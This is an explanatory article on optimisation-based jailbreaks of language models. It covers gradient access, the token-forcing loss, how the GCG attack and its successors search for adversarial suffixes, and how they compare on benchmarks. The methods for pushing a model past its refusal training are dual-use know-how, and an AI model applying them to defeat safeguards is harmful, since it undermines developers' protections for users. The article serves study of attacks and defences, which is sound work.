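# Gradient access and optimization-based jailbreaks of language models

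## What is gradient access, and what can a user without it see?

Gradient access is the ability to compute how a chosen number describing a language model's output changes as the model's input changes. A language model is a program that continues text using billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the computation forward to get an answer, and backward to find which changes to the input would make a particular answer more likely. Someone who uses the same model through a chat window or an API (an interface for sending requests from one program to another) can normally only run it forward. The backward computation can guide a search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse.

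### From text to probabilities

Suppose the maker of a cooking assistant has trained it to refuse dessert recipes, and a user asks it for an apple pie recipe. The chat software puts the user's words inside a longer prompt that also contains the operator's instructions and markers showing who is speaking. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the user controls only one part of what the model receives.

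The software then cuts the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token in later calculations. The model passes these vectors through many layers of multiplication and produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and how the software then draws the next token from them. The software adds the new token to the end of the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

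A refusal is a continuation like any other. Developers make it the likely response to unwanted requests through fine-tuning, a later round of training that adjusts the weights. Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove what the model could say before. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites many cases in which abilities that developers had tried to train away came back, some through jailbreaks and others after further fine-tuning on a small number of examples. So the model can probably still produce the apple pie recipe, but with a low probability. A jailbreak raises that probability without changing the weights.

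### Loss and gradient

An attacker who wants to find such an input by optimisation needs a single number to push down, called a loss. Most gradient attacks use the token-forcing loss. The attacker picks the opening words of a compliant answer, here "Sure, here is a recipe for apple pie", and measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with them. If $x$ is the prompt, $y^{*}$ the chosen opening and $e_i$ the vector that represents the token at position $i$, the loss and its gradient at that position are

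$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^{*}\mid x), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial e_i}.$$

The probability $p(y^{*}\mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of each token in the opening, given everything before it. If an opening had three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product would be 0.01 and the loss about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). An opening that was certain to appear would have a loss of zero.

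The attacker wants the recipe but targets only the opening of the reply. Zou and colleagues argue that a complete target answer would be too narrow, since many different recipes would do and the model may be more likely to produce one of the others. Targeting only the word "Sure" would be too broad, because a prompt that changes the subject and asks for a joke could also produce it. An opening that repeats the request keeps the reply on topic, and the attacker then relies on the model to continue with the recipe. This can fail, because a reply may start with "Sure" and still contain no recipe.

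Each entry of the gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as one coordinate of the vector at position $i$ increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Zou and colleagues take the gradient with respect to a "one-hot" vector, which has one entry per vocabulary token, with a one for the current token and zeros for all the others. This gives a gradient entry for every vocabulary token at every position of the prompt, and each entry is a rough estimate of how putting that token there would change the loss.

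A query gives much less information than a gradient because it tests only one input and returns at most one value of the loss. Suppose the attacker adds 20 tokens to the pie request and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are about a million ways to change one of the added tokens, so trying them all takes about a million forward passes. With gradient access, the attacker can estimate the effect of every change on the loss using one forward and one backward pass, because the backward pass goes from the loss back through the layers to every input position at once.

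The backward pass also takes little compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual rule of thumb that a forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs (floating-point operations) per weight for each token, and a backward pass about twice as many. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains that the backward pass takes twice as many because training requires gradients for both the inputs and the weights of every layer. An attacker who doesn't change the weights can skip the weight gradients, which are half of this work. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, puts each half at 2 FLOPs per weight and token, so a gradient on the input alone should take about as much compute as one more forward pass.

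For a model with 7 billion weights and a text of 100 tokens, that comes to roughly 1.4 trillion FLOPs for the forward pass and the same for the backward pass. The million separate trials would take about half a million times as much computation as the two passes together. This comparison somewhat overstates the gradient's advantage, because its predictions are accurate only for small changes and an attacker still has to test the promising ones. These tests account for most of the computation in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack that Zou and colleagues introduced. The backward pass also needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which the attacker must either store in memory or compute again.

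### Levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on twelve published defences, defines three kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can observe its internal states and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker with logits can send any input and receives a score for every possible token. A black-box attacker with "generation only" sees only the final text.

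Other researchers call the position with scores grey-box, and they do not all draw its borders in the same place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put log-probabilities (the logarithms of the output probabilities) and logits there, but also a view of the model's internal activations and fine-tuning on one's own data. For jailbreak searches the useful dividing lines are these:

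| Access | What comes back | Use in a search for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | An answer or a refusal | Shows whether an input worked |
| Output probabilities (grey-box) | Scores for some or all possible next tokens | Can show whether a failed input came closer than the last one |
| Gradients without the weights | Slopes of a chosen loss at the input positions | Shortlists changes before any test |
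| Full weights (white-box) | The model itself | Allows all of this, plus direct changes to the vectors and weights |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, ranks access to a model's weights strictly above access to its log-probabilities, because someone with the weights can always compute the log-probabilities. It compares an audit to a car inspection, where a black-box auditor can crash-test the car and an auditor with the weights can also examine every component.

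Real grey-box access provides much less information than the version Nasr and colleagues define. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what recent closed models return. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 give up to 20 log-probabilities for each token of the answer, GPT-5 gives none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and dropped the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models have never had it. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities. But many of these endpoints served open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, which an attacker can download.

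Even when log-probabilities are available, they may not be the ones an attacker wants. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main API calls, the option returns log-probabilities for the tokens of the model's own answer. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed APIs show scores for what the model generated but offer no way to score text that the user supplies. So the attacker in the pie example cannot read off the loss for the whole chosen opening. The attacker can see the probability of "Sure" as the first word only if it is among the few that the API returns, and five returned tokens may well all be different ways of starting a refusal.

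The log-probabilities are also noisy. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply kept fluctuating around their averages. This noise makes a small improvement in a prompt easy to miss. Averaging over repeated queries helps, but it takes more queries.

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its gradients, but the model's owner could also provide gradients without releasing the weights. A researcher would submit a prompt and a loss, and the owner would run the computation on its own servers and send back only the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because the outsider can run any white-box procedure indirectly but cannot copy the weights. OpenAI already did part of this commercially when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API, running the training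 computation for them while keeping the weights to itself. However, fine-tuning uses gradients for the weights rather than the prompt, and the customer never sees them. Outside evaluators of leading models usually get less than de facto white-box access, often only black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues report, and part of the developers' worry is that gradients could help an outsider reconstruct the model.

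### Why text is harder to optimise than images

Researchers had used gradients to fool image classifiers for years before anyone reliably did the same with chat models. A pixel's brightness is a number, so an attacker can raise it slightly, check the gradient again and raise it further, with a valid image at each step. Text can't be changed this gradually because tokens are discrete, so the vocabulary has no token partway between "tea" and "coffee".

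A toy model with embeddings of only two numbers shows the problem. Let "tea" be (1.0, 0.0), "coffee" (0.6, 0.8) and "rain" (0.0, −1.0), and suppose the prompt contains "tea" and the gradient of the loss there is (0.5, −2.0). A step of one tenth against the gradient leads to (0.95, 0.2). No token has that embedding, and the nearest one is still "tea", so rounding to a real token undoes the step. The attacker can instead estimate how a full swap would change the loss by taking the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two embeddings. The estimate is a fall of 1.8 for "coffee" and a rise of 1.5 for "rain". But "coffee" is far from "tea", and the gradient at "tea" may be a poor guide to the loss at "coffee", so the attacker needs a forward pass to find the actual loss.

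Casper and colleagues describe several ways round the obstacle. Some attacks replace the choice of a token with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. Others optimise the vectors freely and then project them onto real tokens, which runs into the rounding problem just described. GCG and related attacks keep to real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest swaps. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with two earlier optimisers that work through continuous values, PEZ and GBDA, and neither got the model to produce even one target text exactly. An attacker with the weights can also avoid the problem by feeding the model vectors that match no text, though a chat window will not accept such input.

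In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still judged gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, because small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. They generally recommended methods that search directly over text instead. Many of the million forecasts in the pie example will therefore be wrong, though they are still useful.

### Measuring success

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack gets an answer judged harmful. If an attack on the cooking assistant gets recipes for 30 of 50 desserts, its ASR is 60%. The ASR depends on how many tries each request gets and on the judge, which is the model, rule or person that decides whether an answer is harmful. A rule that looks only for the word "Sure" would count replies that contain no recipe. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by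 hand to rule out such errors.

An attack is universal if one string works on many different requests. A universal suffix doesn't have to be found again for each request, and people with no technical skill can paste it in. To find one, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests and look for a single suffix that lowers the total.

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was optimised on. For example, a suffix optimised on a downloadable cooking assistant might also get recipes out of a rival company's closed one, in which case the attacker doesn't need the closed model's gradients. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and then tried them on commercial ones that have long since been replaced. Success rates ranged from 2.1% on Claude to as much as 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

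## How does the greedy coordinate gradient attack find a suffix?

The greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG) repeats one step several hundred times. Each time, it uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on a random sample of them, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues, who published the attack in July 2023, wrote that all its elements had already existed in very similar forms and that combining them carefully made the attack reliable.

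### Earlier searches over text

Estimating the effect of a swap from the gradient predates chat models by several years. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. They wrote a swap from character $a$ to character $b$ as a vector with −1 in the entry for $a$ and 1 in the entry for $b$. The estimated change in the loss is the gradient entry for $b$ minus the gradient entry for $a$. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier switch a story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. Chaining several swaps fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even counting only confident errors.

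HotFlip relies on the estimate without running the model on the competing swaps to check it. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added that check. To find out what language models know, it adds a few "trigger" tokens to a question. For one trigger position at a time, AutoPrompt takes the $k$ tokens with the best estimates, runs the model once with each and keeps the one that works best. The results showed that text that reads as nonsense can steer a model better than a sensible instruction. With the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each film review, the language model RoBERTa correctly classified 91% of the reviews as positive or negative, compared with 85% with a prompt that the researchers had written themselves.

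Two other methods, GBDA and PEZ, work through continuous values. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA, which optimises a table of numbers $\Theta$ with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary token. It turns each row into a set of weights that add up to one:

$$\pi_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+n_{i,v})/T\big)}{\sum_{w}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,w}+n_{i,w})/T\big)}.$$

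Here $n$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is a temperature. Lowering the temperature brings each row closer to picking a single token. The model receives an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the values in each row. This average is differentiable with respect to $\Theta$, so gradient descent can adjust $\Theta$. At the end, the attacker draws real text from the table. The optimised loss is an approximation, so some draws fail and the attacker has to draw several times. Against BERT, another early language model, the method cut accuracy at sorting news stories from 95.1% to 2.5%.

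*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called PEZ, mainly to write prompts for image generators. PEZ keeps a vector for each position that need not match a real token. Before each forward pass, it rounds the vector to the nearest real token. It computes the gradient there but applies the step to the unrounded vector, so small steps add up instead of being lost to rounding. In the earlier example with "tea" and "coffee", PEZ would keep the point (0.95, 0.2) and continue from there. Its third step would reach (0.85, 0.6), which is closer to "coffee" than to "tea".

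This earlier work did not try to make a chat model do something it had learned to refuse. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tried this with GBDA and with ARCA, a newer optimiser that refines AutoPrompt by taking gradients at several possible tokens. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the conversation to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of tests on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, 61% on LLaMA, and 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid such output. GBDA succeeded in 16%, 10% and 1% of tests on the same models.

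To test whether the attacks had failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles known to have a solution. They fed GPT-2 up to a million short token sequences, each followed by a fixed piece of text, and looked for rare continuations. The next word after "Barack" is nearly always "Obama", for example, but after "The first name [Barack" the model will probably close the bracket. An attack solved a puzzle if it found any sequence that produced the rare continuation. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

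The failures on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. The same researchers also attacked models that accept images, where gradient descent works directly on the pixels, and succeeded every time. About a month before GCG appeared, they conjectured that a better optimiser for text would break text-only models too.

### The objective

GCG minimises the token-forcing loss over the suffix and leaves everything else in the prompt alone. If $r$ is the request inside its chat prompt, $s$ a suffix of 20 tokens and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, the problem is

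$$\min_{s\,\in\,\{1,\dots,V\}^{20}} \; -\log p(y^{*}\mid r, s).$$

As before, $y^{*}$ is the chosen opening of the reply. The chat software still adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the attacker never controls the last tokens before the reply. Carlini and colleagues think this makes the task much harder than the one ARCA was designed for.

Besides being too narrow a target, a full answer fits only one request, so it can't be used to find a suffix that works on many. Scoring the model's own complete answer would also take more computation, because the attacker would have to generate it token by token and then send the gradient back through all of those passes. If the attacker fixes the opening in advance, the model can score all of the opening's tokens in a single forward pass.

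The method depends on the model continuing its reply the way it began. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that starts its reply with harmful text usually continues without any further push, and Zou and colleagues describe the opening as switching the model into a kind of "mode". In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, however, Vicuna swore as intended and then added that it was kidding and had been programmed to be polite.

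### One step of the search

The attacker starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Build a batch of $B$ candidate suffixes. For each one, pick a position at random, pick a token at random from that position's shortlist and swap it in.
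4. Run the model on every candidate, compute the exact loss and keep the candidate with the lowest.

The gradient entry for putting token $v$ at position $i$ is $g_i \cdot E_v$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the current vector $e_i$ and $E_v$ is the embedding of $v$. The estimated change in the loss is $g_i \cdot (E_v - e_i)$. As *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out, the term $g_i \cdot e_i$ is the same for every candidate at a given position, so both formulas put the candidates in the same order. The term differs between positions, but this doesn't affect GCG because GCG makes a separate shortlist for each position.

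The published algorithm doesn't compare the best candidate in a batch with the current suffix before replacing it. If every candidate is worse than the current suffix, the attack still switches to the best of them and the loss goes up. This may help it escape a local minimum, and the attacker can always go back to the best suffix found so far.

### A toy case

Take a vocabulary of five tokens, each with an embedding of one number: "snow" (−1), "fork" (0), "bowl" (1), "oven" (2) and "crust" (3). The suffix has two positions with embeddings $a$ and $b$, the target is the opening of the apple pie recipe, and the loss happens to be

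$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = 1 + (a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(b-3)^2.$$

The search starts from "fork fork", where the loss is 4.25 and the model begins its reply with the target about 1.4% of the time. The gradient is −2 at the first position and −1.5 at the second. There are eight possible swaps:

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 to "snow" | +2.00 | +3.00 |
| Position 1 to "bowl" | −2.00 | −1.00 |
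| Position 1 to "oven" | −4.00 | 0.00 |
| Position 1 to "crust" | −6.00 | +3.00 |
| Position 2 to "snow" | +1.50 | +1.75 |
| Position 2 to "bowl" | −1.50 | −1.25 |
| Position 2 to "oven" | −3.00 | −2.00 |
| Position 2 to "crust" | −4.50 | −2.25 |

Swapping in "crust" at position 1 ranks first by gradient, with an estimated fall in loss of 6. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible for a negative log-probability. The swap actually raises the loss to 7.25, because the loss falls as $a$ goes from 0 to 1 and then rises again, and "crust" lies far beyond the low point.

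With $k = 2$, the shortlist is "oven" and "crust" at each position. Suppose the attack randomly draws a batch of three candidates, which put "crust" at position 1, "oven" at position 2 and "crust" at position 2. Their exact losses are 7.25, 2.25 and 2.00, so the attack keeps the third, "fork crust". The model now begins its response with the target about 13.5% of the time.

The shortlist can also leave out a useful token. The best suffix is "bowl crust", with a loss of 1, but with $k = 2$ the attack never puts "bowl" at position 1, because two tokens farther away always have better estimates. With $k = 3$ it could, but a longer shortlist spreads the same number of tests, $B$, over more weak candidates.

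AutoPrompt differs from GCG only in that it chooses a single position before each step and tests replacements just there. If it had chosen position 1 in the toy case, its two candidates would have changed the loss by +3 and 0, so the step would not have lowered the loss. GCG draws candidates from all positions and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change but found its effect surprisingly large.

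### How far the gradient can be trusted

The ranking is poor in real models as well. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of candidates with their ranking by actual loss, using 640 samples from GCG runs. The agreement was 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. It rose to 0.285 when the ranking penalised tokens whose embeddings were far from the current token's. *TAO-Attack* identifies the same problem. The dot product is larger for candidates that lie in the right direction, but also for those that are farther away, so a distant token in a slightly wrong direction can outrank a near one in the right direction.

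*ADAPT* (2026) found a similar pattern in a harmless task, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. The swaps that improved the result were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, so higher-ranked swaps were hardly more likely to help. However, the top ranks occasionally held exceptionally good swaps, which GCG can exploit because it needs only one good candidate in each batch.

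The large batch therefore makes up for the bad estimates. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a search for tokens that make models misbehave, explains the design of AutoPrompt and GCG the same way. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because GCG still uses the true loss to choose the swap. Because the gradient ranks swaps so weakly, random search, which picks swaps without a gradient, is also a serious competitor for the same amount of computation.

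### Many requests and several models

To find a universal suffix, the attacker sums the losses and gradients over several requests and uses the summed gradients to make the shortlist. Zou and colleagues limit the length of each gradient before summing, which keeps one request from dominating. They also start with a single request and add the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. They found that this worked better than optimising for all the requests from the start.

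The attackers took the same sums over several models to look for suffixes that might transfer to closed ones. Gradients can be added across models only if the models divide text into the same tokens, as different versions of Vicuna do. Otherwise, the entries of the one-hot vectors don't match. An attack on the embeddings themselves can't be shared between models this way because it has no common vocabulary.

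The finished suffixes were mostly gibberish, but some had readable parts. One included a phrase asking the model to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" in front, which is close to what the loss rewards. The search produced this instruction from an arbitrary starting string by following very noisy gradients. Zou and colleagues had the impression that readable parts were more common when they optimised over several requests and models, but they did not measure this.

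### The size of the search

In the 2023 experiments the suffix had 20 tokens, the shortlist held 256 tokens per position, each batch had 512 candidates and the search ran for 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama-2, the numbers are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suffixes | 32,000 to the power of 20 | about 10⁹⁰ |
| Single-token swaps per step | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
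| Swaps on the shortlists per step | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
| Candidates tested per step | batch size | 512 |
| Candidates tested in the whole search | 500 × 512 | 256,000 |

The attack uses the gradient to rule out more than 99% of the possible swaps in each step, then tests a tenth of the rest. Testing every swap in every step would take 320 million forward passes.

Computing the gradient takes very little of the work in each step. If a forward pass and a backward pass each count as one unit, the gradient takes 2 of the step's 514 units, or 0.4%. If the software also computes the weight gradients, the share is 0.6%.

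Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put a search on two models at 513,000 model evaluations. Each of the 500 steps takes 513 evaluations per model, 512 for the candidates and one for the gradient. They judge this to be five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers require, since those may need only one to five gradient computations.

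For a single model with 7 billion weights and a text of 100 tokens, the 500 steps take about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A processor that sustained 100 trillion FLOPs per second would need about an hour. A universal suffix takes more computation because the attacker has to test each candidate on every request. With 25 requests, one step takes 12,800 forward passes.

### Results on two open models in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse. They wrote a benchmark, AdvBench, with two parts. One part holds 500 harmful texts, averaging 16 tokens, which the model has to reproduce exactly. The other holds 500 harmful requests, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. They attacked each of the first 100 items in each part individually. They also optimised one suffix on 25 requests together and tried it on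 100 new ones. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Method | Exact text | Separate suffix for each request | One suffix, the 25 requests used in the search | One suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
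| | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

(At one point the paper's text gives 55% for GCG on Llama-2's exact texts, where its table has 57%.)

GCG clearly beat GBDA and PEZ, but it used about sixteen times as much computation. For every target, GBDA and PEZ each ran 16 searches of 500 steps, or 8,000 forward and backward passes. More computation might have helped them, although they were far behind. When the task was to make Llama-2 produce an exact text, their average final losses were 5.0 and 4.5, compared with 0.3 for GCG.

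The comparison with AutoPrompt is closer. On Vicuna, the two methods did about equally well at getting requests answered, and they tied on new requests. GCG did better on the harder tasks, which were producing exact texts and attacking Llama-2. Some of this advantage may come from the settings. Both methods used a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and a batch of 512, but AutoPrompt works on one position at a time, so it could test at most 256 different swaps per step, while GCG could test up to 512.

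AutoPrompt's 95% on Vicuna is also hard to reconcile with the 8% that Carlini and colleagues had reported for ARCA a month earlier, since ARCA was newer and supposedly better. The change of target is a likely explanation. Carlini and colleagues tried to make the model produce a toxic phrase unrelated to the conversation, while Zou and colleagues tried to make it agree to a request already in the prompt, which is probably much easier. GCG's way of choosing positions can't explain the difference, because AutoPrompt doesn't use it. Zou and colleagues did not test ARCA, so its performance on their benchmark is unknown.

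On Llama-2, a universal suffix, optimized on 25 requests at once, worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes optimized separately for each request worked on 56%. This may be because a suffix that lowers the loss on many requests tends to make the model agreeable in general, while a suffix for one request can fit the wording of a single target. The universal search also used up to 25 times as much computation per step. But each universal figure comes from a single suffix, so another run could have given a noticeably different number.

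Jain and colleagues, a separate group, partially checked these results by optimising suffixes on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. Without an attack, Vicuna complied with 5% of the requests and Guanaco with 31%, so weak safety training accounts for more of Guanaco's result.

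## How much have gradient attacks improved since 2023?

Gradient attacks on language models have become considerably stronger since 2023. Researchers have published more than 20 successors to GCG, most of which try to find a suffix in fewer steps or with less computation. The larger measured gains, however, came from changing the loss that the search minimises and from tuning and combining existing methods.

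### Faster search

GCG needs a large batch of tests at every step because the gradient ranks the swaps badly. MAC, a variant from 2024, tries to improve the ranking with momentum. The gradient at each step describes only the current suffix and can change sharply after a single swap, so MAC ranks swaps by a running average:

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\, g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the newest gradient, and $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the older ones keep. If the average for one token is −4 and its newest gradient is +2, then $\mu = 0.5$ gives a new average of −1, so the token can stay on the shortlist even though the newest gradient alone would rule it out.

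GCG also changes only one token per step, so it needs at least 20 steps to replace a whole 20-token suffix. The company Haize Labs published ACG in 2024 and claimed a 38-fold speed-up. ACG swaps several tokens at once early in the search and fewer later. MC-GCG combines swaps that did well on their own and tests the combinations, because two good swaps can work badly together.

Probe sampling reduces the compute needed to test candidates. A small model scores all of them, and the large model under attack then runs only on the promising ones, plus a few used to check how well the two models agree. The method relies less on the small model when they disagree.

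*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the backward pass with a linear predictor, which estimates the gradient from the activations in one of the model's intermediate layers. On harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, GCG with computed gradients succeeded 49.4% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 17.2% on Llama-2-7B. With predicted gradients, it succeeded 50.9% and 19.4% of the time and produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second. This speed-up is surprisingly large, given how little of the computation in a standard GCG step goes to the gradient. The runs may have tested far fewer candidates per step than usual, or the backward pass may have taken more time than its share of the operations suggests. The attacker has to train a new predictor for every model.

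A greedy search can get stuck on a mediocre suffix, however fast its steps are. To address this, *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) replaces one long run with several runs of a GCG-style optimiser, each with different random draws. It continues from some of the resulting suffixes and picks the final one from everything the runs produced. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compares placing the optimised tokens after the request, as GCG does, with placing them before it.

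### Mixtures of tokens

In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) say that a search over real tokens usually takes more than 100,000 model calls, and they returned to continuous values to avoid this. As in GBDA, each position holds a weighted mixture of tokens, such as 70% "oven" and 30% "bowl". Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes an ordinary step against the gradient and then moves the weights to the nearest mixture that adds up to one, instead of using GBDA's softmax. If a step leaves the two weights at 0.9 and 0.4, for example, PGD changes them to 0.75 and 0.25.

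PGD pushes the weights towards a single token so that rounding doesn't undo its progress. At every step it also rounds the mixture, computes the loss of the resulting text and keeps the best text so far. Geisler and colleagues credit this control of the rounding error for their success where earlier attempts had mostly failed. They report matching the best discrete attacks in as little as a tenth of the time. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) also aims for a more efficient attack, citing GCG's long running time and heavy memory use. It adds a penalty meant to make the vectors round to usable tokens.

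### A comparison at equal compute

A new method can look better than GCG only because its designers tuned it and left GCG at its default settings. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Claudini*, where they ran 33 methods from 2019 to 2026 through the same test. Each method had to make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens, using a 15-token suffix and a limit of 10¹⁷ FLOPs. For a model with 7 billion weights, that limit allows nearly 300,000 forward passes over such short texts, about as many as the 2023 search used. Random targets test optimisation alone, because the model has no existing tendency to produce them that would make them easier to reach.

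The researchers also tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, using 100 trials per method on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the average loss on new targets across five open models, where lower is better. A dash means there is no such result for a tuned version.

| Method | Change from GCG | Published settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | Ranks swaps by direction before size | 3.26 | 3.46 |
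| I-GCG | Rescales the gradient on its way back through the layers | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | Averages gradients over steps | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG | Combines several swaps | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | Filters candidates with a small model | 4.10 | – |
| GCG | None | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| PGD | Optimises mixtures of tokens | 4.44 | – |
| ACG | Makes many swaps early, fewer later | 6.43 | – |
| Faster-GCG | Penalises distant tokens | about 10.8 | – |

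At their published settings, GCG's best successors reached a loss about a quarter lower than GCG's. Tuning GCG's settings lowered its loss nearly as much. PGD matched GCG, and two methods promoted as fast did clearly worse than GCG. Results varied a lot between targets, with standard deviations mostly between 1 and 2, so differences of a few tenths mean little. A loss of 3 is still high, because it means the target text has a probability of at most 5%.

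The test also largely settles a doubt about the 2023 results, in which GCG used far more computation than GBDA and PEZ. With equal computation, GBDA and PEZ still ended at a loss of about 11, compared with 9.2 for AutoPrompt and 7.1 for ARCA.

However, the test counts operations, not time, so it doesn't measure the time PGD saves per request by attacking many in parallel. Panfilov and colleagues also removed most components that only make sense for jailbreaks, such as judges and extra weight on the first word of the reply. A method that ranks low in this test may therefore still be good at getting models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

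### Readable and reusable suffixes

GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, which a reader or a filter can notice. AutoDAN, a gradient attack from 2023, writes its suffix from left to right, favouring tokens that lower the jailbreak loss and that the model rates as likely next words. (Another attack called AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm.) COLD-Attack (2024) adjusts the whole text at once to minimise a weighted sum. Panfilov and colleagues list weights of 1.0 for fluency, 0.1 for the target text, and 0.05 for steering the text away from about 100 typical refusal words. Requiring readable text makes the search harder because it rules out nearly all strings of tokens.

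A GCG search also discards most of the suffixes it finds. AmpleGCG (2024) collects the suffixes that worked in many GCG searches and trains a language model to write more of them. AdvPrompter (2024) trains a model to write a readable suffix suited to each request. The attacker does the search during training, and each new suffix then takes only as much computation as generating a line of text.

Old suffixes can also serve as starting points. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) group harmful requests by meaning and find one universal suffix for each group. For a new request, they run the model once with each stored suffix and start the search from the one with the lowest loss. This initial loss is a fairly good guide to how long the search will take. On Llama-2, its median rank correlation with the number of steps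 to success was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

Their explanation is that successful suffixes shift the model's internal activations in much the same direction, away from refusal. In GCG runs on Llama-2, they found that the direction of this shift after 100 steps already had a similarity of 0.91 to the direction after 500 steps, where 1 means identical. A search that starts from an old suffix therefore begins with part of the shift already made. The total computation still includes finding the old suffixes, but an attacker with many requests can spread that part across all of them.

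### The gap in the objective

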